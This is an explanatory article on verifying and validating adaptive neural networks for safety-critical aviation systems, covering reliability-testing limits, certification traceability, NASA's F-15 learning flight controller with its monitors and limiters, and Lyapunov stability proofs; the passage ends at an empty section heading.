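# Verification and validation of adaptive neural networks in safety-critical software

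## What has to be checked, and why learning makes it hard

Engineers verify and validate software before they trust it with a safety-critical task, one in which a failure can injure or kill people. Verification means checking that a product meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking that both the requirements and the product are right for the intended use. The rules for both were developed for programs that people write line by line. A neural network's behaviour depends instead on numbers that a training procedure sets from data, and an adaptive network can keep changing those numbers after it enters service.

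Engineers want such networks because an adaptive controller can respond to failures, damage or weather that its designers did not foresee. Industrial plants and guided missiles have long used adaptive control, but Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), knew of no commercial aircraft that flew with the kind of adaptive controller they examined.

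### The vocabulary of safety, applied to a fuel gauge

Fuel tanks have awkward shapes and their sensors respond unevenly, so no simple formula converts the sensor signals into a quantity of fuel. Gauges usually look up the quantity in a large table. Two companies, Goodrich and Barron Associates, tried replacing the table with a small neural network, and Wilkinson and colleagues use the project as a worked example.

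A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a fuel gauge that reads high while the tanks run low, so that the crew flies on until the engines stop. A safety requirement is a demand on the system that keeps the risk from a hazard acceptable. For the gauge, the requirement might be that the reading never exceeds the true quantity by more than 2 percent, at any fuel level and in any attitude the aircraft reaches in normal flight. To verify the gauge, engineers compare its readings with known quantities and check that they stay within this limit. To validate it, they have to question the requirement itself, since a gauge can pass every verification test and still be unsafe if the requirement is inadequate. For example, they ask whether 2 percent is tight enough when the tanks are nearly empty, and whether "normal flight" includes a long sideslip.

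The developer then has to persuade somebody else with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The use and environment have to be stated because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. For the same reason, the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) puts explicit claims first in its approach.

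The amount of evidence a developer must provide depends on the assurance level, a grade based on risk that sets how demanding the safety measures must be. Aviation has five design assurance levels (DAL), from A down to E, which match five classes of failure: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effect. Industry uses safety integrity levels (SIL), and car makers use a variant called ASIL. These grades prescribe work to be done more than they measure reliability. Twenty years after their first paper on the subject, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found it "astonishing" that users of the industrial standard still could not agree on what a given SIL allows anyone to claim about the finished system.

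### How a network gets its weights

A neural network consists of simple computing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies every input x by a number w, the weight of that input, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function φ:

output = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The activation function is usually an S-shaped curve such as the hyperbolic tangent. Without the curve, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, which can represent only straight-line relations. In a feedforward network, signals run one way, from the input layer through one or more hidden layers to the output, so the result depends only on the present inputs. If signals can loop back, the result also depends on earlier states.

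Training sets the weights. In supervised training, the kind that poses the fewest problems for verification, the developer supplies pairs of inputs and desired outputs. The procedure runs an input through the network, measures the error E between the actual and the desired output, and works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to it. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

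new w = old w − η × (∂E/∂w)

Here η sets the step size. This method is called gradient descent, and its backward pass is called back-propagation. The procedure repeats until the error falls below a chosen threshold. It can overshoot the lowest point and swing back, or it can settle in a local minimum, where the error is lower than at nearby points but well above that of the best solution.

For the fuel gauge, the training pairs came from the same detailed simulation of the fuel system that would otherwise have filled the table. The developers held back separate data to check that the network had learned the relation rather than merely fitted its training examples. They also worked out mathematically how far the output could vary between tested points. Then they froze the weights. The network needed far less computing capacity than the table, but nobody had chosen any individual weight or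 could tell the shape of a fuel tank by reading the weights.

### Frozen, updated and continuously learning networks

Wilkinson and colleagues define an adaptive system as one that changes its behaviour through active feedback, in pursuit of a goal, when the system or its environment changes. By this definition, the fuel gauge adapted during its design and stopped adapting when the developers froze it. The evidence needed to check an adaptive system depends on when the feedback operates.

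A frozen network, whose weights do not change in service, raises much the same concerns as any other fixed design. The developer also has to show that the training data covered the intended behaviour, that the network's response stays well behaved between the tested points, and that the learning mechanism is switched off and cannot restart in flight.

A network can be updated periodically in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the first, the developer collects field data, retrains the network on the ground and ships a new version. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* of August 2024 classes every such version as "learned AI" and subjects each to safety assurance before use, so the assurance work limits how often the network can be updated. The second is online learning, however rarely it happens. The installed system adjusts its own weights at intervals or when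 triggered by an event, and nobody outside inspects the new weights before they take effect.

A network that learns continuously in service has no fixed version to inspect. The FAA calls such a system "learning AI" and concludes that assurance must address the learning process, because qualifying each successive state is impossible. It regards these systems as a research topic and expects they may need new regulations, such as active performance monitoring or recurrent certification.

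All of these differ from gain scheduling, which conventional aircraft have long used and which can look like adaptation. A flight controller multiplies its error signals by numbers called gains to decide how far to move the control surfaces. A gain that suits low speed is too strong at high speed, where the same deflection produces more force. Engineers therefore compute suitable gains in advance for many flight conditions and store them in a table, and the controller uses the entry for the current speed. The controller's behaviour changes, but the stored gains stay the same however well or badly the aircraft responds. If a wing loses part of its surface, the table still supplies the gains for an intact aircraft. An adaptive controller would compare the actual response with the desired one and revise the gains until the two matched. The table is much easier to verify because it has a finite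 number of entries, all available before the first flight. Wilkinson and colleagues left gain scheduling out of their analysis because ordinary methods already deal with it.

An adaptive system can be deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same initial state and the same inputs. The weight-update rule above contains no randomness, so two identical networks that start with identical weights and receive identical data in the same order will end with identical weights. Conversely, a program that doesn't adapt can give different results on different runs if its threads share memory, because they may reach the memory in a different order. Describing the difficulty with adaptive systems as non-determinism, as people often do, is therefore a mistake, or at least describes a different problem. Wilkinson and colleagues found the words "deterministic" and "non-deterministic"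 so unhelpful that they stopped using them. The difficulty is that an adaptive system's behavior can't be predicted from its design alone. Predicting what it will do at a given moment also requires knowing every input it has received since it was switched on, and the verifier on the ground doesn't have that information.

### Specify, trace, verify

Civil aviation certification is based on the idea that engineers completely specify a system's correct behaviour and verify it before operation (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015, *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*). The main guidance document for software is DO-178C. Engineers use it within a process that starts with what the aircraft must do, from which they derive requirements for each system, then requirements for its software, then a design, then code. Each step must trace back to the one before it, so that engineers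 can follow a piece of code to the requirement it serves, and that requirement to a test whose expected result they wrote beforehand. Coverage analysis identifies any code the tests did not exercise.

This chain of derivation breaks near the bottom when weights are learned. A designer can state that the fuel reading must be accurate to 2 percent but cannot derive from this what the 214th weight should be. In the FAA's description, the learned network itself takes the place of the lowest-level requirements, and it may contain thousands of weights that nobody can trace to a higher-level requirement. Part of the specification is then, in effect, in the training data. If the data omits a condition, a reviewer may have no written requirement in which to notice the omission.

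Traceability is also difficult, because each weight contributes to the output for many inputs and so can't be traced to a single requirement. Code coverage reveals little, because a feedforward network with smooth activation functions runs the same few lines of code whatever the input. One test therefore achieves full coverage but leaves almost all of the behaviour untested. Engineers normally analyse failures by listing the ways each part can go wrong and following the consequences, but the FAA notes that a network's anomalous behaviour may not even be identifiable in advance.

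Some of this damage can be repaired if the network is frozen. Developers can link the requirements to the network by demonstrating its behaviour over the whole range of inputs, as the fuel-gauge team did, even though they could not do so by inspecting the weights. That method relied on having few inputs and a trustworthy simulation to supply the right answers. A network that interprets camera images has many inputs and no such simulation.

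Learning in service makes the system even harder to check. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the adjustable parameters are real numbers, so even a narrow permitted range contains infinitely many combinations, and no review or test campaign can show that the system meets its requirements under all of them. A computer stores only finitely many values, but ten 32-bit weights already allow about 10⁹⁶ combinations. The learned state space is the set of all values that the adjustable parameters can take. When the study appeared, engineers had no accepted way to divide this space into a manageable number of equivalent regions or to measure how much of it a set of tests had covered. A test also needs an expected result, and if the weights have changed through a history that nobody recorded, the tester cannot say what the right output of this particular system should be.

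### How many hours of testing

The argument against validating a system by running it for long enough and counting failures predates the current interest in neural networks by decades. It also applies to a network whose weights nobody can inspect, because this method treats the network like any other black box.

Checking begins with the level of safety that society expects. The FAA's advisory circular *AC 25.1309-1* sets out the principle that the more severe the effect of a failure, the less likely the failure must be. Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable", which is usually taken to mean fewer than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows why this figure is more reasonable than it looks. For one critical system on a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, it means about a one-in-ten chance of a single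 such failure in 30 years. An aircraft has many such systems, so a much looser figure would be hard to defend.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), supply the model. A controller processes K inputs per hour, and each has the same small probability p of producing a failure. The chance of getting through t hours without one is (1 − p)^(Kt), which for small p is very nearly e^(−Kpt). The product Kp behaves as a constant failure rate, λ. So the probability of a clean run of T hours is

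P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT)

Now suppose the true rate were exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, just too high to pass. To claim with 99% confidence that the rate is lower, the tester needs a clean run so long that a system this bad would manage it only once in a hundred attempts. That means e^(−λT) = 0.01, and therefore

T = ln(100) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁹ hours

This is 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years. A thousand test rigs running day and night would need 525 years. These figures assume that the system never fails during the test. A single failure raises the requirement to about 6.6 billion hours.

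Butler and Finelli consider a stricter case, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, and calculate only the expected time to the first failure. This is 114,155 years with ten copies on test and 114 years with 10,000. They add that the cost of fault-tolerant systems rarely allows testing more than ten copies.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result using Bayesian reasoning, in which probability expresses an observer's degree of belief. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). This probability is one half when t equals t₀, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An even chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free observation. The observer can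 shorten the test only by starting with a strong belief that the system is reliable, and that belief needs its own evidence.

Removing faults as testing finds them does not close the gap. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, the failure probability of a program fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining faults would by then almost never cause a failure. Running several independently written versions and letting them vote does not close the gap either. Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard for every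 programmer. Nothing suggests that networks trained on the same data would fail independently.

The argument applies to systems that process many inputs per hour, a limit its authors acknowledge. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month could be tested in only 16 days at ten inputs a second, though they would not call that a real-time system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that merely following a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce risk. Faster computers have also helped. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that emulators make very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt then concerns the test oracle, the mechanism that decides whether each output was correct. They also deny having set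 a universal numerical limit. How much reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the money and the evidence available.

Regulators responded by requiring good development practice instead of evidence that software met the 10⁻⁹ figure. The FAA's guidance of the time excluded software faults from that figure, and the predecessors of DO-178C stated that no available method could estimate the probability of remaining software errors with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini objected that relying on good practice replaces an impossible method with an insufficient one, and they are right that good practice does not show that software meets the 10⁻⁹ figure. Still, for conventional software, good practice consists of the specification, tracing and review described above, and these do not work for a neural network.

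### What a change of weights does to the hours already run

The formula e^(−λT) assumes that the failure rate λ is the same during the test and afterwards. If the network's weights change, the failure-free test hours were recorded on an earlier version of the system.

Software engineers already face the question of how much old evidence survives a change when they repair ordinary programs. A repair usually improves a program, but Littlewood and Strigini observe that the harm from a bad one has no upper limit. To be confident that the program is even as reliable as before, engineers must be confident that the repair introduced no new fault, and the only way Littlewood and Strigini see to gain that confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. For some large systems, reliability eventually stops improving because each repair becomes as likely to do harm as good.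 A training step may change every weight in a network at once, whereas a conventional repair changes only a few lines and a good design can confine its effects.

A record of successful updates gives only limited assurance that the next one will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a development method that has succeeded n times out of n has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. If this formula is applied to retraining, ten good updates leave a one in twelve chance that the eleventh produces a network that falls short. After a hundred good updates, the chance is still about one in a hundred.

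With continuous learning, each set of weights may exist for only a fraction of a second, so no set accumulates a meaningful number of operating hours. The learning rule and the weights can legitimately be treated as a single unchanging system, with the weights as its internal state, so that hours under different weights count as evidence about the same system. But the failure rate then varies with what the system has learned so far. Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that the tester would have to put the system into a random state appropriate to each moment of interest in the mission and test it there. This takes even more testing than a constant failure rate, which already requires more than is feasible. The tested histories would also have to resemble those met in service, and it is hard to say what a representative sample would be for a controller meant to cope with damage that nobody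 anticipated.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest avoiding the problem by designing the wider system so that it doesn't depend on such extreme software reliability. They cite draft guidance for British nuclear plants, under which no safety case may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that failure rate with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free demands, which is feasible on a test rig. Separate safety mechanisms must provide any further reliability the plant needs.

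## NASA's F-15 with a learning flight controller

The Intelligent Flight Control System project put neural networks into the flight controls of a piloted fighter, and in 2006 it let them keep learning in flight. NASA wanted software that could help a pilot land after a control surface had jammed or broken off. A second aim, according to NASA's fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), was to develop ways to verify and validate neural-network software for flight-critical use.

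NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California ran the flights, and its Ames Research Center designed the networks. Boeing programmed the flight computers, and the Institute for Scientific Research in West Virginia built the second-generation networks into the control software. *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, by the project's chief engineer, Bosworth, also lists West Virginia University, Georgia Tech and Texas A&M as participants.

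The aircraft was a heavily modified F-15B with canards, small extra wings ahead of the main ones. It had no mechanical link between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. Four flight computers worked in parallel so that if one failed, the others could outvote it. Each had a processor set aside for experimental control laws. The learning software ran on a faster computer that had no duplicate.

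### A network that described the wrong aircraft

An aircraft's stability and control derivatives are numbers that relate its motions to the forces on it. One, for example, gives the change in nose-up or nose-down moment for each degree of angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A controller can use the derivatives to calculate how far to move each control surface. In the project's first generation, neural networks supplied the derivatives.

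Engineers trained the first component, a frozen network, on wind-tunnel data. In flight it produced the derivatives for the current speed, angle of attack and surface positions, much as the fuel-gauge network replaced a table. A Boeing controller continually recalculated its gains from these derivatives. FlightGlobal reported 15 flights over four weeks in 1999, the last on 23 April. At first the network's outputs went only to the recording instruments, according to Tech Briefs. Later they fed the controller, and the pilot could switch quickly back to the conventional control mode.

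The network provided incorrect stability data on these flights, although the 2002 fact sheet says it was correct. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) reports that engineers had trained the network on data for square engine nozzles, but the aircraft had round ones, and that nobody realised this until after the flights. NASA had told FlightGlobal that the aircraft "overshot a bit" in pitch, and engineers traced the poor pitch handling to the wrong derivatives. This was a failure of validation. Checking the network against its training data could not have found the mistake, because the data described a different configuration.

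When NASA restarted the project in 2001, the team left the error in place to test the components that would learn in flight. An estimation algorithm compared the movements of the control surfaces with the aircraft's response and calculated the actual derivatives. It then subtracted the frozen network's values and marked each difference as valid or invalid according to its variance, persistence and the amount of information in the data. A second network learned the valid differences and stored them by flight condition, adding nodes as needed. In the finished design, the controller would use the frozen network's values plus these corrections.

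The complete first-generation system flew in the summer of 2003 with this last connection open, so the corrections went to the recorders and the control room but did not affect the control surfaces. In a 15-second automatic manoeuvre that moved the surfaces at different frequencies, the system found an error of more than 50 percent in the derivative that relates pitching moment to angle of attack. A second run gave almost the same correction, 0.0024 against 0.0025. The estimated corrections for vertical force differed between the runs by a factor of about two, but they were small relative to the original values. The team had cut the number of estimated derivatives from 26 to 13 because pilots' inputs moved several surfaces together and the algorithm could not separate their effects.

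Williams-Hayes put the corrections into a simulation, and the predicted pitch handling improved from Level 2 to Level 1, the best of three grades. This is good evidence that the algorithm had found a real error, but it is little evidence of how the aircraft would have behaved if the controller had used the learned values in flight.

### Correcting the error directly

The second-generation controller, Gen 2, used direct adaptive control. It measured the difference between the aircraft's intended and actual responses to the pilot, and adjusted the controls to reduce that difference without identifying what had changed in the aircraft.

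The controller begins with a reference model, a short formula that turns the pilot's stick movement into the rotation that a well-behaved aircraft would produce. Next, a step called dynamic inversion runs simplified equations of motion backwards to find the surface deflections that should produce this rotation. The equations describe the intact aircraft and are only approximate, so ordinary feedback adds a correction based on the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. If damage makes the equations badly wrong, the feedback may not be able to cope. Three small networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, then add a further correction:

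correction = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

The b's are the network's inputs. The pitch network's inputs are the commands on all three axes, the pitch error and its accumulated total, the angle of attack, and a constant that lets the network retrim the aircraft. The pitch network has seven weights, the roll network six and the yaw network ten. The networks have no hidden layers or activation functions, and the team removed the products of inputs that this type of network normally includes. Changing a weight is mathematically equivalent to changing one of the controller's gains or adding a new feedback path.

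Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give the rule that changed the weights in flight:

change in W = −G × (U × B + L × |U| × W) × dt

W is the list of weights, and B is the list of inputs. U is the error signal, taken from the ordinary feedback, so it shows how much the feedback is correcting. G is the adaptation gain, which sets the speed of learning, and dt is the time step of 0.0125 seconds, or 80 updates a second.

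The product U × B changes each weight when errors occur together with its input. If a jammed surface makes the aircraft roll whenever the pilot pulls back on the stick, the roll error rises and falls with the pitch command, and the roll network's weight for that command changes until its contribution cancels the unwanted roll. The second product, L × |U| × W, restrains the growth of every weight by pulling it towards zero, more strongly if the weight is large. Both products are zero when the error is zero, so the weights then keep their values.

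The learning rule has no stored examples with known right answers, and its training has no end point. The team added dead zones, thresholds below which an error counts as zero, to keep the networks from adjusting to trivial errors. Engineers flew an undamaged aircraft through moderately aggressive manoeuvres in the simulator and set the thresholds at 120 percent of the errors they saw. They also capped the size of each weight.

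### Clearing the aircraft to fly

The team never proved that the networks would always learn something useful. Burken and Larson (2009), in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, describe an attempt to show stability by Lyapunov methods, which prove mathematically that errors stay bounded, as "not conclusive". In the same month, Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, cited a Lyapunov proof that guarantees bounded errors and weights. Both statements can be true if the proof covers only the idealised algorithm, not the installed system with its data delays and limits.

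The project assumed that the learning computer might send a wrong command at any moment, and limited what such a command could do. The worst case was a hardover, in which a control surface moves rapidly to an extreme position and stays there. The pilots demanded that no disengagement jolt them by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from trimmed flight.

Ordinary software checks came first. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes these checks for Gen 2a, the later version of the system. Engineers drew the algorithm as a block diagram, and a tool translated it into C code. They ran the same inputs through the diagram, the code on an ordinary computer, and the flight hardware connected to simulated aircraft data links. The outputs had to agree only within a tolerance, because the links carried 16-bit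 numbers and the algorithm used 64-bit ones.

A formal test plan then listed each requirement as a "shall" statement with a scripted test, and both the test conductor and a witness judged whether the system passed. The tests covered injected faults, data links, structural loads and piloted flights in the simulator. Engineers corrected some discrepancies by changing a configuration file and left minor ones unfixed. In the earlier hardware tests at Boeing, pilots had found that parts of the cockpit interface did not match the specification, and the project accepted this to save money. These tests show that the flight computer ran the intended learning rule, but they can't show that the rule would reach good weights after every possible sequence of errors.

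The first run-time monitor compared flight measurements such as acceleration and angle of attack with fixed limits and returned the aircraft to its conventional control laws if any went out of range. In a simulated pitch hardover, it disengaged the network at 6 g, too late to prevent the aircraft's momentum from carrying it to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, it never triggered because the sideways acceleration stayed below the limit.

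Engineers therefore added a second monitor, the floating limiter, which checked the network's commands instead of the aircraft's response. It placed a window around the current command. The command could change at any rate inside the window, but the window itself could move only slowly. When a command reached the edge, the limiter held it to the window's speed and signaled the network to stop learning. If the command stayed at the edge for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the limiter disengaged the network. It disengaged the network immediately if the command went beyond a fixed outer range. With this limiter, the simulated pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

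The aircraft's structure needed separate protection because a controller that compensates for a jammed surface uses the others in unusual combinations. The team wanted to run a structural load model on board, but it was too big for the flight processor. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues add in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that it would not have been accurate enough either. Engineers instead used the model on the ground to choose safe manoeuvres and to watch the loads during flight. For the 2006 flights, they allowed only manoeuvres with predicted loads within 70 percent of the design limit. In flight, the load on the ailerons occasionally reached 84 percent of that limit.

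For Gen 2a the load ceiling was 80 percent of the design limit, and the engineers tested it with hardover faults. They simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly and inserted the fault half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. In one case with a canard failure, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200 percent of the design limit without the floating limiter and stayed well below 80 percent with it.

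Pilots could disengage the system in three ways. Switching it on could take 14 button and switch actions, and the control room cleared each selection and confirmed it from the aircraft's data. Pilots could select about 450 configurations from the cockpit, and the team tested and flew a small subset of them.

Several of these protections would have worked however badly the network had learned. Both monitors and the conventional control laws ran in the four redundant flight computers, and the pilot's switches and the restrictions on manoeuvres did not depend on the learning computer either. The dead zones and weight limits were part of the learning software, so a fault in its computer could have disabled them. The automatic limits stopped large, sudden or persistent errors without relying on the network's corrections to be right. However, a network could still make the aircraft harder to fly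 with commands that stayed inside the window.

### Failures on purpose

In early 2006 the team began flying the learning networks with two kinds of simulated failure. The first changed how the canards moved. They normally move with the angle of attack, and the software multiplied this movement by a chosen number. A multiplier of 1 left the aircraft unchanged, and lower or negative values made it less stable in pitch. The second kind froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll, either at its trimmed position or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. Pulling back on the stick then produced half the expected pitching moment, and more roll than pitch.

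Two pilots flew the aircraft with no failure, with a failure but no network, and with both a failure and the network. They held formation with another aircraft and tracked a target through a 3 g turn, all at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Ratings below 4 count as Level 1, and a 7 falls in Level 3. They also rated the tendency to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and enlarge the swings they are meant to stop. The team had to show that adaptation could improve handling by one level.

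With a canard multiplier of −0.5, the network mostly helped. In formation flight, Pilot A's rating for fine tracking worsened from 2 on the healthy aircraft to 3 with the failure, then returned to 2 with the network. Pilot B's rating worsened from 1.5 to 4, then improved to 2. In the 3 g turn, however, Pilot B found that the network made sideways control worse, and his rating for initial sideways alignment with the target worsened from 5 to 6. The failure was also milder than the simulation had predicted, so the network had little to correct.

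The frozen stabilator was a harder test. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes also report the ratings for fine tracking in formation, which are shown in the table. Where Pilot B gave two ratings, the first is for pitch and the second for sideways control.

| Left stabilator frozen at | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| Trim | B | 4 | 4 and 7 |
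| 2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 and 7 |
| 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 and 4 |

Pilot A saw a small benefit in one case and none in the others. Pilot B encountered a sideways oscillation in two of his three cases. His ratings worsened further in the 3 g turn with the stabilator 2 degrees from trim, where switching on the network changed his rating for fine tracking in pitch from 2.5 to 6.

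Pilot A's two ratings at trim also weaken a claimed success. He gave the 5 when he first encountered the failure, and a control-channel fault ended that flight before he could try the network. On a later flight with the same failure, he gave a 3 without the network and another 3 with it. Bomben and colleagues credit the network with a marked improvement from Level 2 on the first flight to Level 1, but the pilot's rating had improved just as much without it. Some other one-level improvements come from better comparisons. In the 3 g turn with the stabilator at trim, for instance, Pilot A's rating for getting onto the target went from 5 to 3 when he switched the network on. Bomben and colleagues recommend using guest pilots who have not practised on the milder failures.

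The network had a measured benefit in at least one case. With the stabilator 2 degrees from trim, Pilot A's network reduced the unwanted roll from a pitch input by about 30 percent, and the aircraft responded faster in pitch.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes also traced the cause of Pilot B's oscillation. They took the weights recorded at the end of his flight, held them fixed in a simplified model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. The main cause was the fourth pitch weight, which fed roll commands into the pitch axis to reduce unwanted pitching. It did reduce the pitching, but it also distorted the roll response. A weight in the roll network could have offset the distortion if it had grown from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5. It hardly changed, because even while the aircraft was oscillating, the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, a threshold meant to stop needless learning.

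### Weights that did not settle

Flights with stronger canard failures gave the best evidence for adaptation. A control loop's stability margins measure how much its gain or timing can change before oscillations grow without limit. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports these margins for a canard multiplier of −1.5. With adaptation, the gain margin rose from 1.7 to 5.0 decibels, meaning the gain could fall by about 44 percent, rather than about 18 percent, before the aircraft became unstable. The timing margin, measured as an angle, rose from 17.4 to 46.3 degrees.

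Bosworth calculated these figures with the weights fixed at their average during a test manoeuvre, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary, so they describe the network at only one stage of its learning. The weights did not settle, especially after the larger failures. They kept changing when the pilot repeated the manoeuvre, and one reached its limit. The aircraft then followed the reference model better, but the higher gain reduced its stability margin at high frequencies and might eventually have made the structure vibrate. The learning rule contains no measure of stability margin, so it would respond only after oscillations had begun. A safety margin measured on one flight therefore doesn't carry over to the next few minutes of manoeuvring, or to another aircraft with a different history.

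The team designed Gen 2a to fix these faults. Burken and colleagues found that one of the old network's inputs included the output of the ordinary feedback, which came from the same error that drove the learning. The product U × B in the learning rule therefore usually had the same sign, so the weight tended to grow in one direction, which raised the gain. Data took 0.05 to 0.06 seconds to pass between the learning computer and the flight computers, and with this delay a high gain could cause oscillations. These produced larger errors, which made the weight grow even faster.

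The redesign removed that input and replaced the dead zones for each weight with one per axis, set at 2 degrees per second for roll. It also slowed learning during violent manoeuvres, made unused weights decay and changed the yaw control to use the sideslip angle. With the stabilator frozen at trim, the largest roll-rate error in a series of banked turns was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation, about the same or worse with Gen 2, and 7 with Gen 2a. The average rating for fine tracking in formation was 4 without adaptation, 5 with Gen 2 and 3 with Gen 2a.

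The improvement is substantial, but the team tested the new design on the same failure that had exposed the faults of the old one. A failure the designers had not studied would have been a stronger test. Burken and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need more pilot ratings.

### From a test aircraft to an airliner

The project showed that engineers can let a network change a piloted aircraft's control laws in flight, as long as independent equipment limits the network's commands and the aircraft can return to a conventional controller. Real turbulence and sensor noise did not disrupt the learning, and the network did not worsen the aircraft's handling when nothing had failed. The floating limiter disengaged the network 14 times. Bosworth attributes the disengagements he had observed to very aggressive flying rather than runaway commands, so the evidence that the limiter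 can stop a hardover comes from simulation.

Returning to the conventional controller was safe partly because the failures were simulated. Disengaging restored the baseline aircraft, with a working stabilator. The team avoided simulating larger failures because the jolt of that transition would have been too great. If a stabilator were really jammed, disengaging the network would not free it. The crew would then have to rely on control laws designed for an intact aircraft, in the kind of emergency that adaptation is meant to handle.

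The limiter also depended on knowledge of the failure that nobody would have after real damage. Its window had to drift faster after a failure so that the network could retrim the aircraft, and engineers chose the speed according to the type and size of the failure they were about to inject. In pitch, the setting rose from 1 to 50 and then 90 degrees per second cubed for a stabilator frozen at trim, but stayed at 1 for one set of canard failures. Bomben and colleagues similarly say that the whole controller needed so much tuning that it contradicted "the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

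A civil applicant would also lack other protections, since an airliner has no control room monitoring its structural loads and carries passengers rather than test pilots who have rehearsed the failure. The handling ratings came from two pilots at a single speed and altitude, which is far too little data to estimate how often the system would make matters worse. Researchers also used the project's networks to develop monitors of confidence and stability and to extract readable rules from the weights, as later sections describe. This was additional research and did not form part of an approved route to certification.

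The networks were supposed to reduce the coupling between pitch and roll, but Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no established criterion for how much reduction is enough. Civil certification requires a complete specification, which engineers could not yet write for a damaged aircraft.

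## Stability proofs, run-time monitors and fallback controllers

The F-15 team let networks learn in flight without a conclusive proof that the installed system was stable, and relied on independent limits to contain them. Among other researchers, some try to prove before flight that a learning controller will remain stable. Others doubt that any proof will cover every kind of damage, so they measure how well the network is learning during flight and keep a simpler controller ready to take over.

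### A learning controller with one weight

The smallest useful example has one quantity to control and one number to learn. Let x be an unwanted motion, such as a roll rate that should be zero, and suppose the aircraft amplifies it at a rate a that the designer does not know. The controller applies a correction u in proportion to x, and it raises its gain k for as long as any unwanted motion remains:

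x' = ax + u

u = −kx

k' = γx²

The prime marks a rate of change per second, and γ sets the learning speed. Substituting the second line into the first gives x' = (a − k)x, so the motion grows while k is smaller than a and shrinks once k is larger.

Stability here means that x and k stay within finite bounds, and convergence means that they settle. To prove either, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, V, which reduces the whole state of the system to one number that is never negative and never increases. Energy plays this part for a pendulum with friction. The pendulum can only lose energy, so it never swings higher than it started, and nobody has to calculate its path to know that. For the learning controller, a suitable function is

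V = x²/2 + (k − a − c)²/(2γ)

where c is any positive number. It appears only in the proof. The first term grows with the unwanted motion, and the second grows with the distance between the gain and a + c, a value large enough to control the aircraft. The rate of change of V is

V' = x × x' + (k − a − c) × k'/γ

V' = (a − k)x² + (k − a − c)x²

V' = −cx²

The unknown a has cancelled out. V never increases, so x and k stay bounded. V decreases whenever x is nonzero and cannot go below zero, so x must approach zero.

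With a = 1, γ = 2, x(0) = 1 and k(0) = 0, dividing x' by k' eliminates time and gives x² = 1 + k − k²/2. The gain k is too small at first, so x grows. It peaks at √1.5, or about 1.22, after 0.38 seconds, when k reaches 1. By about 2.2 seconds x has fallen below 0.1, and k settles near 1 + √3, or about 2.73.

The proof does not fix the final value of k. If the same aircraft starts with x(0) = 2, k settles at 4 instead of 2.73. The motion x converges to the right value in both cases, but the learned gain depends on the disturbance during that run.

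### What the proof leaves open

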